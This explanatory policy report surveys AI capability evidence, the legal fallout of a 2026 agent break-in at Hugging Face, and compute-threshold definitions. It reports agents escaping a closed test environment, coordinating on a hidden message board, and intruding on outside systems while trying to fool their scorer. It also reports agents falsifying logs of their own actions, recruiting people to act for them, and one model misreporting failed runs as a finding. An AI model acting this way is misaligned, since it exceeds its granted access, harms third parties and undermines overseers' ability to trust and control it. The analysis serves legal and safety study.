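The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of those two changes on the earlier GPT-5.6. Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also needed the adapted setup.

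In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributes the result to the "harness", the software around the model. This is only partly fair, because the score on the standard setup rose by more than 60 points in six months, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 per cent of levels. People also use models inside such software, so a regulator that tested a model without it would underestimate what the model can do in practice.

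The ARC-AGI-3 results look more like a jump than anything in AISI's or METR's data. But the games don't test dangerous abilities, so a model that masters them is not necessarily a threat. The results support the claim that models can now learn unfamiliar things quickly, which should make governments less confident that they can list the dangerous abilities in advance.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

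The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main contrary view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

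Their argument depends on the delay between an invention and its effects. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, organisations have to adopt it, and people have to rearrange their work around it. Each of these steps can only go so fast. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electricity, because the large gains came only after they redesigned their factories around many small motors instead of just replacing the steam engine. On this view, a model's test scores could double every few months while the economy changed at its usual pace, and governments would have time to adapt.

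Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A very capable system can do little without access to money, machines and accounts, and people decide how much access to give it. They would therefore put most safeguards where harm occurs. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email filter or a bank's fraud department has more information. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a law that concentrates on the most capable models puts its safeguards in the wrong place.

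Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later clarified their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that people who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model would not refute the thesis. Narayanan defended it again in October 2026 on The Ezra Klein Show, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). The episode description summarizes his argument as the claim that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for society to have a road map.

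Tests on real work give them some support. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. In October the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements, but a manager would still have rejected or returned every piece of work. In one case GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a token budget, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was studying.

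The next month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82. GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, though only with the adapted setup, so a government that relied on that test alone would be misled about how well the model does office work.

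In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar argument from data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. He compares these data with an extrapolation of METR's chart to September 2026, which gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI (about twelve minutes) and 177 times the one at Google (about nine minutes). The contrast is probably too strong, because the 26.7 hours is a projection from other test scores, and Naam acknowledges the objection that some tasks in a real workplace are impossible for anyone.

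Businesses have been slow to adopt AI. About a quarter of American firms use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that the share of companies seeing any effect from AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) argues that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

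AI's effect on jobs is unclear. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). These studies would be easier to reconcile if AI had already transformed the economy.

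Epoch's results also suggest that it is risky to rely on adoption staying slow. A model that does 65 per cent of a task properly saves little time, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. Once a model can do the whole task properly, the employer can hand the task over. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Adoption could therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly, at least in small organisations that can change their routines easily.

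### Danger does not wait for adoption

Most of this evidence concerns how fast AI will change the economy. It is much less useful for judging harm, which can occur without wide adoption. A criminal group needs only one capable model, whether or not three-quarters of businesses use AI. The summer's escapes happened in developers' own tests, before any customer was involved.

Slow adoption may even make attacks more dangerous. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations change slowly, defenders will be slow to adopt AI too. A hospital that wants to use AI to find security holes in its software has to get a budget, choose a supplier and avoid breaking the machines that keep patients alive, while an attacker can start the same evening.

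They reasonably answer that attackers face obstacles too. Thieves have to find a buyer for stolen data, and making a pathogen takes physical laboratory work that no model can do. Defenders can also get the better models first, which Trump's June order tries to ensure by giving "trusted partners" early access. This answer is stronger for biological weapons than for hacking, where a model can carry out most of the attack itself, as AISI has shown. For hacking, at least, the case for special rules does not depend on AI transforming the economy.

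The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Narayan, the minister, compared AI with the steam engine and the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor make the same kind of comparison. They could accept that AI will be as important as those technologies and still deny that it needs a licensing system.

### What official statements rest on

Narayan's statement of September 2026 rests on AISI's measurements. He reported the trend correctly, and he could have presented the figures to Parliament in a much more alarming way. But he did not mention that AISI was uncertain whether this was a new trend, or that nobody was defending its simulated networks.

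In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen said that AI was moving faster than even its developers anticipated. Her evidence was the developers' own expectations, which are a poor basis for law because companies that need investors have a reason to promise rapid progress. Her claim has still held up better than that source would suggest, because recent forecasts have often been too low, even when the forecaster had no commercial interest. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and within two months she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

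In his December 2025 order, Donald Trump argues mainly from rivalry with other countries. Countries have also raced to build aircraft and computer chips, so a race shows that a technology is valuable, but not that it has entered a new stage. Only his June 2026 order ties its rules to what a model can do.

### What would change each side's mind

Governments that see a new stage should reconsider if doubling times in both AISI's and METR's tests returned to eight months or more for about a year, or if the best models kept failing against networks with active defences. AISI is developing tests against such networks, and their results will matter more than another doubling on its present tasks. Evidence that ordinary security measures reliably stop agents from escaping would weaken the claim that the behaviour is new, but not the claim that the trend is fast.

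Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be seriously weakened if large employers began handing whole jobs to AI within months of a model passing a test such as Epoch's, because they predict slow change even after the technology works. Successful attacks on well-defended organisations using models as good as the attackers' would count against their confidence in resilience. Firm evidence that AI has doubled the pace of AI research, and that the pace is still rising, would also count against their view. Some of that evidence may already be in the material that Anthropic redacted. A government with a legal right to see that material could examine it without publishing it.

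## Does existing law already cover advanced AI?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of whether existing laws can deal with harm from advanced AI, because OpenAI's agents did the damage, no person seems to have intended it, and the facts are unusually public.

### The summer's incidents

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, in a closed environment without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some joined after writing in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

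OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack mainly to a research model that the company never planned to release. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards used in its public products to measure what the models could do.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
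| 5 July | After agents cause an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident, fixes some weaknesses and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates a security alert and connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

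Accounts of the harm differ. Hugging Face said on its website that five customer datasets had been accessed, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But the company's policy manager told a panel in August that the agents had read no datasets or user records, MLex (2026) reported. The main harm appears to have been the time Hugging Face spent on investigation and repairs.

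Anthropic then checked its own test records and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) notes that two of the three had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic blamed a configuration mistake that left test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models they had no access. Meta and AISI disclosed incidents of their own. Narayan told Parliament that in some of the summer's cases, agents tried to get real people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

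### Computer-misuse law when nobody intended the intrusion

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly broke into another company's systems in this way would be committing a crime. The main federal hacking law in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or knowingly sent code to cause damage, but it does not require malice or a profit motive.

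Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could rely on a clause that covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it was reckless to run a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the outside world. However, "recklessly" applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and OpenAI's staff do not appear to have intended any access to Hugging Face.

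The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite are limited to unintended damage after a person or company deliberately took the first step, whereas OpenAI's agents took that step themselves. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, deliberately sent a program into other people's computers. It spread across university, government and military machines and disrupted many of them. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to cause the damage. In 2021 a court in Georgia let a car owner sue Porsche over the harmful side effects of a remote software update, which Porsche had sent deliberately without intending those effects.

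A prosecutor would do better to look for evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. Whether it ignored the signs or missed them could decide a criminal case. A jury might infer intent if managers knew that agents were entering other people's systems and let them continue, but managers who failed to notice were at most careless.

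Trump's June order makes hacking with AI a priority for prosecutors, but it cannot remove the need to prove intent. Hugging Face could bring a civil claim under the same Act, but only over a violation, so it would also have to prove intent. The Act also bars civil claims for negligent software design.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 would be at least as hard to apply. Its basic offence requires a person to make a computer perform some function with intent to gain access that they know is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers recklessly impairing a computer, but it also requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised. If agents escaped from a British laboratory without anyone there realising, neither offence would seem to apply.

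This may well be the right result. Criminal law normally reserves its heaviest penalties for people who meant to do wrong or knew they were doing it, and prison would be harsh for an engineer who misjudged a test environment. A legislature that disagreed could create an offence of recklessly letting an AI system break into other people's computers, which a court could not do by interpreting existing law.

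### Negligence and product liability

Negligence law does not require intent. A claimant would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, and each new incident makes the next one easier to foresee.

OpenAI has supplied much of the evidence against itself. It acknowledges that it should have responded faster to some early signals. Its software for monitoring what models write in their reasoning was not running on this test. The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT.

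OpenAI's best defence is that it had tested the closed environment and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. But agents had already escaped during training in May and June, which weakens this defence.

Narayan thinks known security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. This also helps a claimant, because a court could treat that practice as the standard of reasonable care. He admits that the affected organisations had all met cyber security standards, but those standards were for keeping intruders out, and it was the developers who had not done enough to contain their agents. British ministers are considering whether to add more on containing autonomous AI to official guidance or a forthcoming statutory code.

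California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) includes AB 316 among the laws that bear on the OpenAI breach.

The bigger obstacle is that American courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, without injury to a person or damage to property. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused such damages to businesses that lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face could argue that it was the direct target, and that the intruders interfered with its property by running code on its servers. That argument is reasonable, but no court has ruled on it in a case involving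 an AI agent.

Courts could also hold AI developers liable without proof of carelessness. They already apply this rule, called strict liability, to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, and the law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for extending it to some AI development. A judge might hesitate because companies test whether models can hack partly to make the models safer, and strict liability could discourage some useful tests along with the careless ones.

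Product liability is a poor fit because it generally concerns defective products that a company has supplied to others, and OpenAI had not supplied this model to anyone. Florida's pending suit against OpenAI pleads strict liability as well as negligence (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026), but it concerns ChatGPT, which is on sale. Even if Florida won, the ruling would have little bearing on a research model inside a laboratory.

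### California's suit against OpenAI

Hugging Face's remedies are uncertain, but states have powers that a private victim lacks. Fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that they intended to take "decisive action" (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month. California's Rob Bonta, a Democrat, went to court on 16 November.

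California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on two broad laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares, and prosecutors have traditionally used it against problems such as polluted rivers and blocked roads.

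Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, then failed to follow its own policies. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also says the company admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material. Wells (2026) reported in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that Bonta used a press conference to reject the idea that "we can pass off the blame to machines".

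The state wants a court order that would make OpenAI end the alleged practices and remove the danger, which would probably matter more than the money it seeks. It wants the company to return money and profits obtained through those practices, and to pay $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The penalties could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer.

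OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the company's technical report, the independent investigation and stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has notified the affected organisations.

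A company does not escape liability just because its competitors are equally careless. American courts have held since a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that a whole industry can fall below the standard of reasonable care. Still, the complaint about being singled out has some merit, because if every laboratory has the problem, an order against one leaves the others free to continue.

The two sides also disagree about who discovered the attack. Bonta says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI said in August that it detected the attack through its own monitoring and then notified Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI realised what its agents had done about a week after they had finished.

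Lawyers disagreed about such a case before Bonta brought it. Vivian Dong, of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, told MLex that a state could treat differences between OpenAI's public safety promises and its conduct as false advertising. Alan Raul, who lectures at Harvard Law School, thought it a "stretch" to apply consumer law to an internal test that did not directly affect consumers, and expected that "a wise judge would not accept it". He also doubted that the damage was significant enough for a good nuisance case.

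Bonta's complaint partly answers Raul. It alleges further attacks, including on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, and it asks the court to address a continuing danger as well as past damage. California courts have stretched nuisance law before. In 2017 an appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. That precedent fits Bonta's claim that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, but lead had poisoned many children, and nobody has reported an injury from the break-in. The deception claim looks stronger because it depends on what OpenAI told its customers rather than on how much damage the agents did.

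### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

Ordinary breach-notification laws mostly require the organisation that lost the data to report the breach. Here that would be Hugging Face, and it would have to report only if the intruding agents had taken the kinds of personal information those laws protect. The agents' developer has no equivalent general duty.

California's SB 53 was the obvious candidate, because similar laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect. SB 53 covers incidents during a developer's internal use of a model, while it is unclear whether the EU's reporting duty applies to unreleased models. But under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Jonathan Snow, a state emergency-services official, told a hearing on 10 August that the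 break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

Snow may have answered too early. SB 53 also covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Sixteen days after the hearing, METR reported that agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications. The argument from deception is stronger than one based on injury, but the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer, so a court might not see this as deceiving OpenAI, and the risk of catastrophe would be hard to prove.

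A duty to report the break-in would not have revealed it much sooner, because OpenAI went public a day after it linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, well within the 15 days that SB 53 allows. A duty to report escapes that hurt nobody would have been more useful. Outsiders could then have asked questions in late May, or after the July outage, before OpenAI resumed testing. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason. OpenAI now wants California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

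### Whether anyone could have stopped the test

No American regulator had clear authority to stop the test, and CAISI, which knows most about such models, depends on developers' consent. A court could in principle have issued an order, but only if somebody had asked for one, and the people at risk did not know the test was taking place. If the laboratory had been British, AISI would have had no power to intervene.

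The bills before Congress that would let officials block a model would close part of this gap. They might not have prevented the break-in, because the dangerous activity was a test, and companies use tests to find out whether a model is unsafe to release. METR reports that this set of experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Requiring officials to approve every such experiment in advance would delay a good deal of safety research.

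A narrower rule would fit the facts better. It could require a developer whose agents escape to stop similar tests, tell a regulator, and resume only after an independent check of the repairs. OpenAI has voluntarily adopted something like the first step, though it can change that policy at any time. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

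### The case for technology-neutral law

Australia's government relies on technology-neutral law, which regulates conduct or harm whatever tool people use, so lawmakers do not have to predict the next invention. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act two years before Morris released his program, and the courts could still apply it to him. Negligence law has similarly adapted to railways, cars and medicines. A judge deciding whether OpenAI was careless does not need to define frontier AI or set a threshold for training compute.

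Liability law can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay for carelessness has a reason to be careful. Cohen and colleagues already advise AI companies to record each decision to relax a safeguard, along with the risk assessment and the people who approved it. Having to write down its reasons may make a company think harder about them.

Critics reply that existing law applies only after harm has occurred. The California suit is a partial exception because it seeks a court order to prevent future escapes, but it began four months after the break-in and could take years. The threat of damages also gives managers less financial reason to prevent a catastrophe than society would want, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. And a victim that never notices an intrusion, like two of the three in Anthropic's case, will not sue.

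Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, defends the states' use of flexible older laws but told MLex that it would be "a mistake" to think those laws make specific AI laws unnecessary. He wants transparency before a serious incident, not only after one. The investigation of the break-in supports his view. METR's two researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI at the company's invitation. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR stands by its findings and says that, except where it notes otherwise, the company removed nothing important to them. But it also discloses that some of its editorial decisions reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, which would not be a concern for an investigator with legal powers.

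The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants deeper inquiries into such cases. These could take months and would examine, among other things, whether particular training runs had taught the models to misbehave. Courts can order a company to hand over documents once someone has sued, but they cannot set up a permanent body to investigate every serious escape and publish its findings.

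| Gap | Can courts fill it? |
|---|---|
| Whether a company that ignores warnings "intends" an intrusion by its agents | Partly. Judges can interpret intent but cannot drop it from an offence |
| Whether the developer must pay a victim's investigation and repair costs | Yes |
| Whether unsafe testing is an unfair practice or a public nuisance | Yes, where state law is broad enough |
| Reports of escapes that injure nobody | No. A court can order them from one defendant but not from the whole industry |
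| Independent checks before a developer starts or resumes dangerous work | No, with the same exception |
| Power to halt a test or a release | Only if someone sues and persuades a judge in time |

Existing law therefore covers the break-in better than it first appears, but mainly by deciding who pays for the damage. The remaining gaps concern information and prevention. Filling them would be fairly cheap, since a company with no escapes would spend little on complying with a duty to report them.

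### Rulings that would settle the question of liability

The San Francisco court may have to decide early whether California's claims can go ahead. If it rules that internal testing is a business practice under the Unfair Competition Law, or that a continuing risk to other people's computers can be a public nuisance, the state will be able to challenge unsafe testing before anyone is badly hurt. Only an appeals court's decision would bind other judges in California, and other states could still decide differently under their own laws.

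On computer misuse, the most useful ruling would come from a federal appeals court deciding whether a company intentionally accesses other systems if it has clear warning that its agents are breaking into them and lets them continue. On negligence, California's Supreme Court could settle whether a hacked company can recover cleanup costs when it has suffered no other loss. Hugging Face would be the natural claimant, but it has been working with OpenAI on repairs and may prefer not to sue. If California and OpenAI settle as well, there will be no ruling from this case.

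## Can a statute define the new stage?

A law that requires AI developers to report escaped agents has to specify which developers it covers, clearly enough for a company to tell whether it is one of them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper on the bill Labour was then preparing, called "frontier AI" "a poorly defined term". Most lawmakers have avoided defining it in words and instead count the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

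### Estimating training compute

A language model learns from text that its developer has split into tokens, or word fragments. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, because the computer has to trace the error to each layer's inputs as well as to its parameters. That makes roughly six operations per parameter per token. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the training compute *C* is

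*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1 in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but well under half the 10²⁶ that Biden used in 2023 and California uses now.

A model's total parameter count can overstate its training compute, because many newer models send each token through only part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a third of the EU's threshold. A regulator who used the full parameter count would get 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

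The formula also leaves out whatever the developer does after pre-training. Reasoning models go through a lot of reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and the developer's software adjusts them according to the results. California and New York count the computing used for this and for fine-tuning towards their thresholds. The EU also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Only the developer has full records, so outsiders must rely on estimates.

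Even specialists sometimes confuse total operations with operations per second. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* gives the Korean threshold as 10²⁶ operations "per second", but the threshold applies to the cumulative total. Biden's order set a threshold for models based on total operations and also required reports on computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

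### The tests compared

The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the EU's test as of 27 July 2026, after the Omnibus, with the figure still at 10²⁵. The American entries below follow the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the 2026 text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced in July, before Trahan revised it. The last row is Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

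| Law or bill | Training compute | Company size | Capability or impact | Official designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ creates a presumption | No test | High-impact capabilities qualify a model at any compute | Yes, by the Commission |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ | No test | Must also be state of the art and able to affect life, safety or basic rights widely | Minister sets the detailed criteria |
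| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties | No test | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties | No test | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Over 10²⁶ | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; upper tier, more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | No test | No |
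| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Over 10²⁶ | No test | No test | No |

A developer whose model exceeds the EU's threshold can try to show that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria such as the size of its training data, its performance on tests and how many businesses use it. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the full list from Annex XIII of the Act.

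South Korea sets three conditions, the first of which is compute, and Eichen explains that a model has to meet all three. In California and New York, compute alone decides which general-purpose models count as frontier models. Suppose a laboratory used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The EU could place that model in its top class, but none of the other laws or bills in the table would cover it.

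### Why legislators chose compute

Compute is useful as a threshold mainly because it gives early warning. As Pinsent Masons points out, the EU's legislators reasoned that a company should know in advance whether it will cross the threshold because training takes so much planning, and they required it to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing.

A compute threshold also exempts almost all developers. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies then developed. Training one cost tens of millions of euros, so a university or start-up was unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and New York also exempts academic research at its universities.

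Biden's officials treated compute as a stopgap. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by its abilities. The definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. But there was no agreed way to measure those abilities, so the order used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations until the Commerce Department could set technical conditions. The department never did, and California later made the same figure its permanent test.

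### How capable models stay below the threshold

Better training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, a developer could by December 2026 match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 9 × 10²³. Their range for the halving time was wide, from five to 14 months, but even the slowest rate would cut the compute needed to a quarter over that period.

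DeepSeek reported that its V3 model matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 on most tests, five months after Llama 3.1's release and with less than a tenth of the compute. The EU presumes that Llama 3.1 has high-impact capabilities but does not presume the same of DeepSeek-V3.

Distillation is a more direct route. A developer has a large model write answers, explanations or worked solutions, and trains a small model to imitate them. If the large Llama model writes a trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, that takes about 8 × 10²³ operations. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on those tokens and nine trillion others would take another 1.8 × 10²⁴. The total is about 2.6 × 10²⁴, far below every threshold in the table, although the small model has learned from one that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

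New York's legislators wrote a rule to address this problem but later removed it. An early version of their bill, published by the New York State Senate, treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The law Hochul signed in December 2025 kept the rule only for distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The 2026 replacement text has no such clause. It counts later modifications to an existing model, but a distilled model is usually a new one. The replacement closely matches California's law, which developers had good reason to want, but it leaves neither state with a provision aimed at this gap.

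Training compute also excludes the computing used to run a model, which affects how well it performs. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to process the 100 million tokens that AISI allows in some of its hacking tests. That is forty times what AISI's standard limit allows, but only two millionths of the EU's threshold. A user can therefore improve a model's performance considerably without changing its legal status.

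### How many models are above it

Some capable models stay below the thresholds, but a growing number exceed them. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models over 10²⁵ by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. It also forecasts that more models will pass the thresholds each year than the year before.

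The growing number of models above compute thresholds weakens the argument that the thresholds affect very few models, though less than it seems to. The number of companies covered grows more slowly because one company can release several models a year, and California's revenue test limits that number further. The EU has no revenue test, so a mid-sized European developer could eventually have the same duties as Google for a model that was far from the best in the world.

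Officials may not know how many models exceed a threshold. In September 2025 Asia Business Daily reported that no model, Korean or foreign, met South Korea's training-compute standard of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch had by then estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about five times that amount. xAI had not published a figure, so the estimate could be wrong. Still, a threshold is hard to enforce if a ministry and a respected research group can disagree about whether any model has crossed it.

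### Testing capability instead

A statute could test models for dangerous capabilities instead of measuring the compute used to train them. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) criticised the Korean Act for "blunt" compute thresholds and called for oversight based on performance. A capability test would cover a dangerous model that was efficient or distilled, and leave out a large, harmless one. Trump's June 2026 order already uses classified tests of hacking ability.

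But the result depends on how officials run the test. A law with a threshold of 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered GPT-6 Astra if officials had tested it with the setup adapted to OpenAI's models, but not if they had used the standard one. Lawmakers could sensibly require testers to use the best setup available, but a better one may appear soon after the test.

Capability tests also come late, because the model may already have been running inside the laboratory before there is a result, as OpenAI's was before it reached Hugging Face. Somebody also has to choose the tests, and a list written in 2023 would have included many chemistry questions and probably little on whether a thousand agents could organise themselves on a message board.

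### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the law should apply to particular companies, chosen for example by their annual spending on AI research, rather than to particular models. A large AI company's security, testing and internal use of AI affect all its models. A company also changes more slowly than its products, so a legislature would not need a new definition for each training method.

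California's revenue test only excuses smaller developers from the heavier duties. Large developers still have those duties only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so if a large company distilled a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, SB 53 would not require it to assess that model's risks.

Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, because a laboratory can spend billions before it sells anything. The FRONTIER Act's test of AI spending was meant to address this. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes it as a way to reach laboratories with modest revenue and enormous budgets, and suggests that the public might finally learn what Safe Superintelligence, a secretive company valued at $32 billion, has been doing. But under the July text, a developer had to pass both the revenue and spending tests to count as large, so one that had taken in less than $50 million over three years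 would have escaped the heavier duties however much it spent. Changing "both" to "either" would close this gap, but it would also cover some companies with large sales and small research budgets.

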